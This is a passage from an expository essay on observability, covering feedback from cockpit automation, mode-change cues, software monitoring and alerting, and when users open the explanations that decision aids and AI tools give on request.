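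This brief account doesn't make clear how much the crew already knew about the engine. Norman describes in more detail a fuel leak that a captain reported to NASA's incident database in 1987. Soon after a three-engine airliner leveled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling, although all the engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, and meanwhile saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the imbalance had reached about 2,000 pounds.

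The autopilot moves the pilots' own controls, so the turned wheel had been in front of them the whole time, but none of the three noticed it until the fuel gauge reading led them to check. Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the turned wheel, despite having read the original report. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that knowing about the cue in advance is not enough when normal cockpit work draws attention elsewhere.

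Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would not be flying in either case, but a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier.

A human colleague can also fail to provide feedback. In 1979, the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack, while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the silence did not stand out. The aircraft crashed, killing the captain. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds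 and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem. Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to show that automation is not the essential problem, and the crash also shows that a missing response is informative only if people normally get one.

Designers understandably leave such feedback out because the automation works without it. An engineer assigned to build a device that holds the wings level has finished the job once the device does so, whether or not it provides feedback.

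### What to signal, and how soon

Woods and Sarter specified that feedback should show when the automation is having trouble doing its job, as in turbulence, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority, and when it is competing with someone else for a control surface, as the autopilot and pilots did at Nagoya. It should not signal ordinary corrections.

A hypothetical autopilot shows why Woods and Sarter wanted the signal to build up in stages rather than sound at one fixed threshold. Suppose the autopilot can correct by turning the wheel up to 20 degrees and rarely needs more than 3. If a fuel leak increases the correction by half a degree a minute, an alarm at 18 degrees leaves the crew 4 minutes before the limit. If a failing engine increases it by 20 degrees a minute, the same alarm leaves them 6 seconds. An alarm at 3 degrees would leave them 34 minutes for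 the leak and 51 seconds for the engine, but it would also sound often in rough air. A staged display could show a quiet mark once the correction left its usual range, and add a sound only when the limit was a few minutes away at the current rate.

Norman thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for a particular case, such as increasing wheel correction or a fuel level falling in the wrong tank. The difficulty was that the next fault would be in some other system, and nobody would have written a monitor for it. This is a serious objection to adding warnings case by case, but it applies less to a display of the autopilot's effort. Ice, a weak engine and a fuel imbalance all make the autopilot work harder, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate which will occur. The crew would still have to find the cause, but they could start looking earlier.

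Both reports also warn against excessive feedback, which Norman compared to a nagging back-seat driver. Woods and Sarter proposed building prototypes and adjusting how noticeable a signal is compared with everything else in the cockpit, when it appears relative to other work, and how much detail it gives. Finding the right settings would require data on how crews performed.

### Signals to the skin and the corner of the eye

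Pilots have to look directly at an airliner's mode labels and read them. Following earlier work by Woods, Sarter writes in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that a better signal would let people notice it while doing something else, get some idea of what it concerns, and judge whether it matters without turning their attention to it. Touch and peripheral vision seemed promising because cockpits made little use of either.

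*Good vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) tested whether touch could alert pilots to mode changes they had not commanded. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a computerized airliner and watched for these changes. A third of them had only the usual labels, a third had only a small vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both. The pilots' other work ranged from almost nothing, with the autopilot flying, to managing the automation, and they also had to detect events such as nearby traffic.

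Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that pilots with only the labels noticed 83 percent of the changes, while those with the wrist device noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the device responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about a second faster. The device helped most when pilots were busiest, and it did not worsen their performance on the other tasks.

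The device also indicated the kind of mode change, vibrating on the inner wrist for one kind and on the outer wrist for another. According to Sarter, pilots misinterpreted 7 of 168 changes, or about 4 percent. They sometimes missed a vibration when they were using that arm, for instance to move a control, and an aircraft's own vibration might mask the signal in flight.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, compared the usual labels with two displays designed for peripheral vision, a more conspicuous version of the labels and a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Color showed which of two kinds of change had occurred. With either display, pilots noticed more changes and responded faster than with the usual labels, and they did no worse on their other visual tasks. They misidentified only 1 of 576 changes, but that total includes changes they never noticed.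 They still missed a considerable number when they were managing the automation, and vibration worked better in those conditions.

These experiments are good evidence that the channel used to signal a mode change affects whether pilots notice it. They are weaker evidence about unexpected changes, because the experimenters had asked the pilots to report mode changes and presented many of them. The pilots at Bangalore and Strasbourg were not waiting for a mode change. A vibration might help even more when pilots aren't expecting a change, since it doesn't depend on them looking, but neither experiment tested that.

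Touch can also carry continuous information. Mortimer's *Pilot Flight Simulator Performance Under Distraction and Vibrotactile Situation Awareness* describes simulator experiments in which pilots with few visual instruments wore an array of vibrating devices that gave them cues about the aircraft's orientation. Accidents increased as the flying became harder, and the vibration cues reduced the accident rate.

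### Why pilots miss the box around a new mode

Many cockpits already display a box around the new label for several seconds when a mode changes, to attract the pilot's eye. Pilots often miss it, even though in laboratory experiments on attention, something that suddenly appears at the edge of vision is very good at drawing a person's gaze.

Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004) looked for the reason in what surrounds the box. According to *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), participants tried to notice simulated changes to mode labels while the researchers varied the clutter, the layout and how much each change stood out. In an earlier report by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter, which Sarter summarizes, people detected significantly fewer cues when the cues appeared among moving objects of a similar color. The classic laboratory result came from plain, still backgrounds,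 and it does not apply to cockpit displays, which are full of such objects and have constantly moving tapes of numbers. Apollo 13's controller had a similar problem with two changing numbers among 54.

*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) fits a model of noticing to these data. The model moves a simulated eye around the cockpit, sending it more often to places that stand out, change frequently, matter to the task and are easy to reach from where it already is. In the version that fitted best, the eye makes two fixations a second, and the pilot misses an event if the eye hasn't landed on it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. If each fixation had a 5 percent chance of landing on the mode label, the pilot would miss the change 46 percent of the time (0.95 to the 15th power). A designer can reduce the misses by making the change stand out more or by putting it somewhere the pilot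 already looks.

The model's results for different conditions had a correlation above 0.95 with what people did. But the researchers had adjusted its settings to match those results, so this correlation measures fit rather than prediction. In a later test on other simulator studies, the correlation across six conditions was 0.73.

### Noticing a change without understanding it

Even if everyone notices a cue, they may not know what it means. Nine of the 747 pilots described earlier looked directly at the label VNAV ALT and did nothing, and a vibration on the wrist would presumably have directed them to the same label. The vibration and color cues distinguished two kinds of change, whereas a modern airliner has dozens of modes. Other researchers therefore changed what the display showed.

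One redesign puts a green border around a flight reading, such as airspeed, whenever the automation is controlling it. If the airspeed has no border, the pilots have to control it themselves. Without this display, a Boeing 777 pilot who wants to know whether the automation is controlling the airspeed has to read the autothrottle label, remember that HOLD and THR mean the autothrottle is engaged but not controlling speed, check the vertical mode label in case that mode is controlling speed instead, and then confirm that the autopilot is on.

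In a trial of this design, 20 people, 12 of them qualified pilots, watched five simulated flight situations and called out changes in speed, altitude and mode. With the borders, their glances at the display were shorter and they rated their workload lower. Pupil size, a rough indicator of mental effort, did not differ significantly. These results are relevant because the definition of observability concerns the work left to the person, but they don't show that the participants noticed more. The experimenters had told them to watch for mode changes and counted a callout as correct if it reported the new text, whether or not the person knew what the text meant.

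*Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) tested a display whose wording described what the aircraft was doing rather than which control mode was active. Three groups of airline pilots flew a complete flight in an MD-11 simulator. One group had no special preparation, another first completed a training program on how the automation controls climbs and descents, and the third completed the program and also used the new display. Training improved performance, and training with the display improved it more. Because no group used the display without the training, the experiment can't show whether the display would help untrained pilots.

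A vertical profile display draws the path the aircraft will follow in a climb or descent, as the moving map does for turns. Vakil (1996) built one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*. It showed the current mode, the modes expected next, and what would happen at each transition. For example, it could show in advance that a climb at a fixed vertical speed would reach a speed limit and change mode, as in the earlier 737 example.

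Airline pilots used the prototype in a simulator, in seven situations based on known mode problems, including a failed glideslope transmitter, a wrong target set by the other pilot, and an unexpected climb during an approach. With the display, pilots did significantly better in some situations and never did worse. Their understanding of what had happened also improved. Their performance did not improve where another display already showed the relevant information explicitly, as one would expect if the prototype helps by saving pilots the work of combining data.

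A profile display can also reveal errors that a cue for mode changes would miss. Feary and colleagues cite an analysis by Vakil and others of 184 incident reports in which the automation surprised a crew. In 20 percent of the reports, the crew had failed to detect or anticipate a mode transition, and 46 percent involved data entry mistakes, with some reports falling into more than one category. If a pilot types in the wrong altitude, this causes no uncommanded mode change and so may not trigger a vibration, but the path drawn on the display would still end at the wrong height.

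Few of these ideas have changed the standard mode labels. Mumaw writes in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that the interfaces on the newest jets have changed little, for economic reasons. A manufacturer that redesigns the display risks delays in certification and higher training costs, and its pilots may no longer be able to fly several models on one license rating. Mumaw therefore proposes a supplementary display that airlines could add to existing aircraft, with simple graphics showing what the automation is doing and will do next. SKYbrary's *SE208* (2025) reports that government, industry and universities have completed a joint program to develop systems that make crews more aware of what their aircraft's systems are doing.

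### Asking practitioners what counts as an event

All these displays depend on a designer's decision about what to show. The designer of a cockpit display can start from the list of mode changes, but a hospital monitor has no such list. It produces continuous readings of heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, all of which change constantly.

Christoffersen, Woods and Blike (2007) had anesthesia practitioners watch streams of patient data and mark the events they saw. Psychologists had used a similar method to study how people divide ordinary activity into separate actions. They asked people watching a film to press a button whenever one action seemed to end and another to begin.

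A designer can compare the marks with the existing alarms. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure falls from 120 to 95 just after the anesthesiologist gives a drug that normally lowers it. An alarm set at 100 sounds, although the anesthesiologist expected the drop. The anesthesiologist then gives another drug to raise the pressure, but five minutes later it is still 95. No new alarm sounds because the number hasn't changed, but an experienced person would be likely to mark this moment. A display designed around that event would need data on when the second drug was given and how soon it should work, and could draw the expected rise beside the actual flat line.

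The method partly addresses a difficulty that Woods and colleagues had raised about highlighting, which is that somebody has to define what is expected before anything goes wrong. Designers can at least base the definition on what practitioners recognize, instead of on whichever limits are easy to program. But people marking events in a recording can give it their full attention, which nobody in an operating room can do. They also can't mark something whose significance they don't recognize, so a display built only from their marks could fail to signal a problem that was new to all of them. Where practitioners disagree about a moment, it may be better to show the relationship between the readings and leave the judgment to the viewer.

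### How to measure observability

Observability has no unit, but experimenters can measure several of its effects. The closest method to Woods and Sarter's critical test is the unexpected-event probe, in which participants encounter an event they have no reason to expect and the experimenter records whether they notice it. Wickens and colleagues collected 25 sets of such results from realistic flight simulators. The events included an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path, and a cockpit warning light or severe weather alert. On average, pilots missed 32 percent of the events.

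Pilots can be truly surprised only once, so an experimenter who repeats a probe is soon measuring their performance on an easier task. When the event was visible through the windshield, pilots missed 50 percent of first events but only 23 percent of later ones. Using one probe per pilot avoids this problem but requires many pilots. If a new display reduced misses from 50 to 25 percent, an experiment would need nearly 60 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Sklar and Sarter had seven in each group, which was enough only because every pilot experienced many mode changes.

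Experimenters can preserve some of the surprise by disguising the purpose of a study. In the MIT study of descent modes, for example, they told pilots that the study was about manual takeovers. Experimenters can also note what participants mention without a prompt, or ask afterward about something outside their task. If people using one display can report a slow drift in a reading that nobody asked them to watch, and people using another can't, the first display has helped them notice more than they were looking for. Questions asked during the trial are less suitable, because participants learn from them where to look.

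Time to detection measures how quickly people notice a change, but the importance of a delay depends on how much time they have to respond. A three-second delay makes little difference at cruising altitude but could matter a great deal on final approach. Recording what alerted them is also useful, because a pilot who reads the display and one who feels the aircraft drop may both report a wrong mode, but only the first had a chance to prevent the drop.

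People can notice a change without understanding it, so Vakil separately rated how well pilots understood each situation. Experimenters can also ask people what the system will do next, which people can answer without knowing the name of a mode. Experimenters also need to measure performance on the rest of the job, because added signals can disrupt it.

### What added cues cost

Every new display takes some attention from something else, and the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues reviewed show that the loss can be large. Some studies used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. Others used head-up displays like the one in the MIT experiment. Both kinds of display help pilots follow the intended path.

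| Events visible outside the aircraft | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Highway in the sky, first unexpected event | 55% | 33% |
| Head-up display, all unexpected events | 36% | 27% |

Pilots flying through the tunnel were thus considerably more likely to miss something like another aircraft on the runway. Wickens and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunneling, in which a compelling display holds a person's attention at the expense of everything else. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because they pooled studies that differed in other ways. Still, the display did poorly on the critical test, since it made the aircraft's planned path very easy to see but made pilots less likely to see what they weren't expecting.

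This is a reason for some caution about richer displays, including the vertical profile. Vakil's pilots did no worse with the profile in any of the situations tested, but all of those situations concerned the automation, and a pilot absorbed in the profile might miss something outside. Brief signals seem less risky, since neither vibration nor peripheral cues reduced performance on other tasks in the experiments described above.

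However, those experiments added one kind of signal for one kind of event. If designers gave the fuel system, the engines and the radios their own vibrations too, pilots would have to tell them apart, and each signal would stand out less. Sarter notes that people detect a cue faster when it comes through the sense they expect, and are slower to detect cues through other senses. A cockpit that relied heavily on vibration might therefore make pilots slower to notice a light.

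A signal can disrupt people less if it shows how likely or urgent a problem is, so that a busy person can safely leave it for later. Sarter describes alarms that distinguish a possible failure from a probable or certain one, and reports that under high workload they are better than on-or-off alarms at helping operators decide whether to interrupt their work. The designer also has to decide who controls the timing of the interruption. In a 1999 comparison by McFarlane, which Sarter summarizes, people who had to deal with interruptions immediately did so promptly but made more mistakes in the task they had left. People who could negotiate the timing were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked leaving the interruption too long. For example, an autopilot alert could reasonably wait for the crew to finish a radio call if the autopilot had half an hour of control left, but not if it had only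 50 seconds.

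## Logs and dashboards in software operations

Engineers who run large online services have to decide when a problem is worth interrupting somebody. They take turns being on call, and software pages the person on duty, even at night, when something seems wrong. A program can easily record almost anything it does, so these engineers usually have plenty of data. They call the ability to use that data observability.

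### Logs, metrics and traces

When customers of an online shop complain that paying takes too long, the shop's engineers can consult three kinds of record. A log is a stored, time-ordered record of what a system did. One line might record that the bank declined the card for order 8812 at 14:03:07. A metric is a number that summarizes many events, such as failed payments per minute. Engineers usually view metrics as graphs on a page called a dashboard. A trace follows a single request through every program that handled it, and might show that the fraud check took 2.1 seconds of a 2.4-second payment.

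Metrics save space by discarding detail, which can hide a problem. If 95 payments take a tenth of a second and five take two seconds, the average is about 0.2 seconds, which doesn't show that one customer in twenty is waiting much longer. *otel first principles* (2026), an engineer's introduction to the subject, describes two ways to keep more of the detail. A histogram counts how many operations fall into each range of durations, and a heat map shows those counts as shading over time. On a heat map, the slow payments would form a separate, faint band.

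The software industry took the word "observability" from control theory. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides tools for producing logs, metrics and traces, defines it as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs. This definition is looser than the mathematical one because it involves a person who understands the system. According to OpenTelemetry, engineers make a system observable by adding code that emits these records, and the project leaves storage and display to other tools. A team could follow this advice completely and have the data available, but still be unable to understand the system's internal state from it.

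### A jigsaw and an outline

Fred Hebert made this criticism while working at Honeycomb, a company that sells observability tools. His *Data Availability Isn't Observability* (2024) compares the control-theory definition of observability with the one from cognitive engineering. The two sound similar, but the second includes the work of extracting meaning from data, which Hebert thinks software engineers tend to forget.

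Hebert illustrates the difference with Carl Bloch's 1866 painting *In a Roman Osteria*, shown once as an unassembled jigsaw and once as an outline. The jigsaw contains the entire painting, with every piece the right way up. The outline contains much less, but someone new to the painting learns far more from it at a glance. During an outage, engineers may have little time to look longer. People who already know the painting can manage with the jigsaw, much as Ehman could read a page of coded radio signals.

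Whoever draws an outline chooses which lines to include and may leave out a detail that later matters. Hebert therefore wants to keep all the data and add the outline to it.

Honeycomb's customers send it data by more than one route, and its engineers had set three overlapping reliability targets for receiving that data. A single failure further inside the system could therefore page them three or more times. Many of the measurements also used the names of internal functions, so a programmer who renamed a function could silently break a target, which had happened at least once. Hebert suggests labeling all these events "ingest", after what the customer is doing, and keeping the route and function name as extra details. One target could then cover every route, and people who didn't know the code could still understand the data. Hebert doesn't report having tried this design.

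### The models inside a dashboard

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, argues that Honeycomb's difficulty is general. According to his *Why you can't buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023), every such set of displays contains implicit models of the system and of the person using it. For example, a dashboard with one graph of processor load per server suits a system whose faults appear as overloaded servers and an engineer who thinks about it server by server.

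Hochstein imagines a company's in-house system for building, checking and releasing new versions of its software. The system starts the checks but fails to detect that they have finished, though the servers might all look healthy. A good display would show that the checking function had stalled and then lead the engineer to the program and database that carry it out.

This approach comes from Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher who in the 1980s described systems at five levels, from their purpose at the top to their physical form at the bottom. People explain a working system from the top down and a fault from the bottom up, so an engineer looking for a fault has to move between levels. In another post on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein reports never having seen a software display that supported this well; at best, one tool linked to another.

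A vendor can't supply the whole model, because only people who know the system know what each part is for. This is a good reason to doubt that a company can simply buy observability. It is less clear how much a display built to Hochstein's standard would help, since Hochstein had found none to test.

### Comparing failures with an allowance

Some alerts already include an expectation. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in its handbook on running services, starts from a service level objective, a target for the share of requests that should succeed. Suppose the target is 99.9 percent over 30 days. The service can fail completely for 43.2 minutes (0.1 percent of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days), or fail one request in a thousand all month, and still meet its target.

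Suppose 1.44 percent of requests fail, which is 14.4 times the allowed rate. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so an hour at the allowed rate uses 1/720 of the allowance, and an hour at this higher rate uses 14.4/720, or 2 percent. The whole allowance would last 50 hours. Google suggests paging an engineer when failures use 2 percent of the allowance in an hour.

The same problem would be much harder to see in the raw log. If the service handles a million requests an hour, the log gains 1,000 error lines an hour even when the service is exactly on target. At 14.4 times the allowed rate, it gains 14,400 an hour, or four a second, but the individual lines look the same. Without the alert, an engineer would have to be watching the log already, count the error lines, and know both the number of requests and the target to recognize the problem.

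A simpler alert that goes off whenever at least 0.1 percent of requests fail over ten minutes could do so 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Google instead combines rules that cover different periods. Besides the one-hour rule, an engineer gets a page if failures average more than six times the allowed rate over six hours, and a ticket to deal with later if they exceed the allowed rate over three days. The table applies these three rules to a service with steady traffic and no earlier failures.

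| Requests failing | Multiple of the allowed rate | How long the allowance lasts | When an engineer hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 43 minutes | Page after 52 seconds |
| 10% | 100 | 7.2 hours | Page after 9 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 3 days | Page after 3.6 hours |
| 0.2% | 2 | 15 days | Ticket after 36 hours |

The worse the failure, the sooner the engineer hears about it, which avoids much of the problem Woods and Sarter saw with alarms that have one fixed threshold. The allowance also works without the designer predicting the cause of the failure, as does the boiling line that could have helped at Three Mile Island.

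However, an alert of this kind goes off only after requests have begun to fail, and it covers only the failures that engineers chose to count. It also works poorly for services that receive few requests. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure uses almost 14 percent of its monthly allowance for failures, even though it may be unimportant. Engineers can monitor several such services as a group, but Google warns that one of them could then fail completely without the failure counting as significant for the group.

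### The case for recording everything

Many engineers would object that targets catch only the kinds of failure someone has thought to measure, and that the worst failures are often new. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system without knowing its inner workings, and so to handle "unknown unknowns". On this view, engineers should record every request in as much detail as is practical and decide later what to ask.

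Suppose a service receives a million requests in an hour and 500 fail. This is 0.05 percent, half the allowed rate, so the service is meeting its target. But all 500 came from one customer, and every request that customer has sent since updating its app has failed. A count of total failures can't reveal this because it doesn't include who sent each request. Engineers also couldn't prepare a graph for every possibility, since 1,000 customers, 20 app versions and five regions make 100,000 combinations. If the record of each request includes its customer, app version and region, an engineer can group the failures by customer, then by version, and find the pattern within minutes, even if nobody foresaw this failure.

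Which data matters depends on the situation, so nobody can be sure beforehand what is safe to discard. A dashboard with 20 carefully chosen graphs reflects its designer's guesses about what will go wrong. Detailed records let engineers investigate even when those guesses were mistaken.

But an engineer still needs a reason to run the query. In this example, the customer would probably notice the failures first and complain. Keeping more records can also make the search harder. O'Reilly's *The State of Modern Observability* compares finding the right data in large modern systems to looking for a needle in a stack of needles, and recommends linking logs, metrics and traces so that software can analyze them together. This makes it easier to investigate a suspected problem. The software could also help engineers suspect one by regularly grouping failures by customer and alerting someone when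 nearly all of one customer's requests failed. Its designer would have to assume that customers' requests normally succeed, but wouldn't have to know that a new app version would cause the failures.

### How engineers notice problems

Before the US stock market opened on August 1, 2012, a system at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the firm's order router and identified an error. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator, and did not act on them. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that employees generally did not review such emails when they arrived.

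In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight Capital's order router sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Counting failed requests might not have revealed the problem, because the router was successfully sending orders it should not have sent. A display comparing market orders with customer orders would have shown nearly 19,000 of the former for each of the latter. A router may properly split one large order into many smaller ones, so the designer would have to choose a threshold for an alarming ratio, but this ratio would have been hard to mistake for normal trading.

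SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017) examines how engineers deal with problems as they develop. It draws on a workshop that David Woods's group at Ohio State held with Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX, where engineers from each company presented an incident they had contained. The participants found that alerts drew attention to a problem but usually didn't identify its cause. Monitoring tools mostly covered problems that someone had anticipated, and the first signs of a problem often gave little idea of how serious it was.

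In one case, a service that hundreds of teams used to test software became unresponsive. An alert indicated that the machines running the tests couldn't handle their jobs, so the engineers deleted stale machines and later restarted the whole service. It recovered, then failed again. They eventually found errors in the logs that pointed to a separate message server run by an outside company. That company's console showed the server as healthy, and its staff said the same. The engineers moved to a new message server anyway, and the problem went away. The logs had given them a better idea of the cause than the alert had.

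In another case, logging itself slowed a server so much that simple commands took minutes. Logstash, a program that received the server's log messages, was processing them too slowly, and the backlog had reached the server. The company also recorded every command its engineers typed, for audits and incident reviews. Each command now had to wait until the attempt to record it timed out, so the engineers' efforts to diagnose the problem slowed the server further. They did not consider a cause outside the server until late in the response.

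The workshop covered only three incidents, which the companies chose themselves, and Woods helped originate the distinction between data availability and observability. It is therefore better evidence of how noticing and diagnosis can go wrong than of how often they do. But it draws on detailed records and on engineers who were there, whereas SNAFUcatchers describe public incident reports as "pale and stale".

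In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 public reports in the VOID, a database of software incidents, for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "alert". The search returned 459 reports, which an initial round of coding reduced to 189. The codes covered whether automation had helped to detect the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or been part of the solution, and whether people had intervened manually. People had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents that involved automation.

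The 75 percent figure covers only publicly reported incidents, so it would be a mistake to read it as the share of all faults that need human help. Faults that software fixes before anyone notices may never be reported. Suppose automation encounters 1,000 faults, fixes 960 unnoticed, and leaves 40 that lead to public reports. If people have to step in for 30 of those 40, they are needed in 75 percent of reported incidents but only 3 percent of all faults. Hochstein warns about this kind of mistake in *The perils of outcome-based analysis*, using the example that 68 percent of US traffic deaths involve sober drivers, which doesn't mean that sobriety is dangerous. The study does suggest that people usually have to help resolve publicly reported incidents involving automation, so they need to see what the automation has been doing. It doesn't measure how well their displays showed this.

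### What logs do well, and what they need

Engineers use logs heavily during diagnosis because the entries are in chronological order, which helps them work out what led to what. SNAFUcatchers found that even engineers with sophisticated monitoring tools searched the logs directly when something confusing happened. Logs also provide accountability because they can show who entered a command and when. After an incident, companies use logs, chat records and interviews to reconstruct events. How much people learn from these reconstructions depends on whether they read them. One engineer joked that a company's library of past incidents was a "write-only memory", meaning that people added to it but didn't read it.

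All these uses begin after somebody has a question. A log helps people notice a problem only if something compares it with what should be happening and alerts them to the difference. This is especially important when the sign of trouble is a missing entry. Suppose a program backs up a database every night and writes "backup complete" at about 2 a.m. If the program stops running, it writes no error message, and a search for errors finds nothing. An alert that goes off if the line hasn't appeared by 3 a.m. would catch the failure on the first night.

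Engineers also need to know what automation has recently changed and what it is about to do. *Making your Automation a Better Team Player* (Nolan, 2023) gives the example of automatic software upgrades, which often run on many machines at about the same time without notifying the operators. Nolan links this practice to an outage at the monitoring company Datadog in March 2023, and recommends displays or uncluttered logs that list past and planned actions with their settings, along with controls that let operators suspend or cancel actions. Nolan also advises against alerts that name a single cause, because specific suggestions tend to make people think of fewer alternatives. It is better to mention what has caused the problem before and explain how to check.

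Even a display of planned actions can leave out something important. Terraform, a tool for changing computer infrastructure, can list changes before it makes them. Nolan quotes an engineer at Slack, the workplace messaging company, whose team used Terraform to manage its internet address records. When the team tried to turn off a security feature for those records, it missed a critical warning because it was working through Terraform.

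## Explanations that a decision aid gives on request

An explanation on request is an account of a system's output or action that appears only when the user asks for it. Software that recommends a diagnosis, a repair or a treatment often has a button that shows the reasons for the recommendation. Pressing it takes much less work than searching a log, because the user gets a few sentences about the item already on the screen. Designers have offered such explanations since at least the 1980s, partly hoping they would help people catch a machine's mistakes.

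### Technicians and an expert system

Many early decision aids were expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) describes a typical session. The user starts the program and collects the data it requires. The program then offers a solution, and the user may ask for an explanation, usually a justification, before accepting or overriding the solution. Woods objected that designers used the person mainly to connect the machine to its surroundings. They also expected the person to filter out bad solutions, although researchers knew very little about how well people could do this or what kinds of explanation would help.

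Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The machine directed the diagnosis and the technicians gathered data for it. The work often departed from the designers' plan. Technicians met situations outside the machine's competence, received instructions too vague to follow, and had to recover from errors. To get past these problems, they needed substantial knowledge of their own and an active role in the diagnosis, but the design had not given them that role.

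A made-up case shows why an explanation might not have helped much. Suppose the machine prompts for the voltage at test point 4, but the technician measures test point 14 by mistake and enters a low reading. The machine then identifies the power supply as the likely fault and prompts for three more readings from it. If the technician asks why, the machine correctly gives its reason, a low reading entered for test point 4, which matches what the technician remembers typing. A running display of the suspected fault and the readings it should produce would have been more useful, because the technician would have seen a normal next reading beside a much lower expected value.

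### Why the question comes second

The argument against relying on explanations on request has four steps.

1. The explanation appears only if the user asks for it.
2. Busy users ask mainly when something seems odd to them.
3. Whatever made it seem odd must have reached them before the explanation did.
4. So if nothing else alerts the user, the explanation stays hidden and cannot alert the user either.

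An aid that depends on such explanations therefore does poorly on the critical test, which is whether people notice more than they were looking for.

The second step is the weakest, since people also open explanations out of curiosity, out of habit or because a rule requires it. A pharmacist who opens every explanation can find an error without having suspected one, but they would find the same error with fewer clicks if the program always displayed its reasons. A pharmacist who opens one explanation in five at random would see only about a fifth of the errors that the explanations could reveal. The argument applies most strongly to people who ask for explanations selectively, and how many people do so has to be measured.

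An explanation can also reveal a different problem from the one that prompted the question. Suppose a truck driver asks a route planner why it avoided a low bridge, and learns that the program has the truck's height as 5 meters instead of 4. The driver has found an error that would have affected other trips too, but only because the detour prompted the question. If the program had the height as 3 meters, it would have sent the truck toward the bridge by the usual road, and the driver would have had no reason to ask.

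### Never requested, too late, or false

If the satellite receiver on the Royal Majesty had had a button marked "Why this position?", pressing it would have produced a true explanation, that the receiver had fallen back on dead reckoning. But the officers saw nothing wrong with the position, so they would probably never have pressed the button.

A true explanation can also come too late. By the time the A320 crew at Bangalore had a reason to ask about the descent mode, even an instant and accurate answer could not have saved them. In less serious cases, a late explanation means extra work. Woods quotes a 1984 complaint about programs that lay out integrated circuits. The program does most of the job but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. Because the engineer doesn't know why the program placed things as it did, he or she has to rethink the problem from the beginning. An explanation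 at that point would save some of the rethinking, but an earlier one might have let the engineer change the layout before the program built on it.

An explanation is false if it misdescribes how the system reached its output. For practical reasons, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used false explanations in part of an experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, and received suggestions from what they took to be an AI. In the first round, the researchers chose the suggestions themselves, then calculated how well each fact about a student fitted the chosen answer and colored the facts red or green accordingly. The colors appeared to show the reasons for the suggestion, and participants could not have learned from studying them that they did not.

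These defects need different remedies. Tying an explanation more closely to the computation behind an output makes it more accurate, but doesn't help officers who never press the button to request it. An early alert can get people to ask in time, but it can't correct a false explanation and may do harm by leading more people to read one.

### How often people look

*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) reports how often 16 people who used chatbots more than once a week reviewed the reasoning chain, the step-by-step working that some models produce before an answer. Nine reviewed it rarely (for one to three answers in ten), two never did, and only three did most or all of the time. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, and the figures are the participants' own estimates.

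*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) recorded which explanations participants opened while using a programming tool that flags possible security flaws and gives a concise explanation of each. Six of the 16 participants opened the optional longer explanation, 12 times in all. Twelve opened the short explanations of individual steps in the program's trace, 134 times in all. These had the advantage of being attached to something participants were already examining. The paper concludes that the concise version was enough for most findings. That may be right, but the counts would be the same if some participants had wrongly accepted a finding and seen no reason to read on.

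*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found much more checking in another experiment, in which people assessed claims with the help of an AI's predictions and could open two evidence documents for each claim. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents every time, and only three of 208 opened neither. So people don't always ignore information they have to click to see, at least when assessing claims is their whole task. Participants still followed incorrect AI advice about 36 percent of the time. Logs from everyday use are closer to ordinary conditions. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found link clicks on at least 15 percent of one tool's reports, although following a link is only roughly comparable to opening an explanation.

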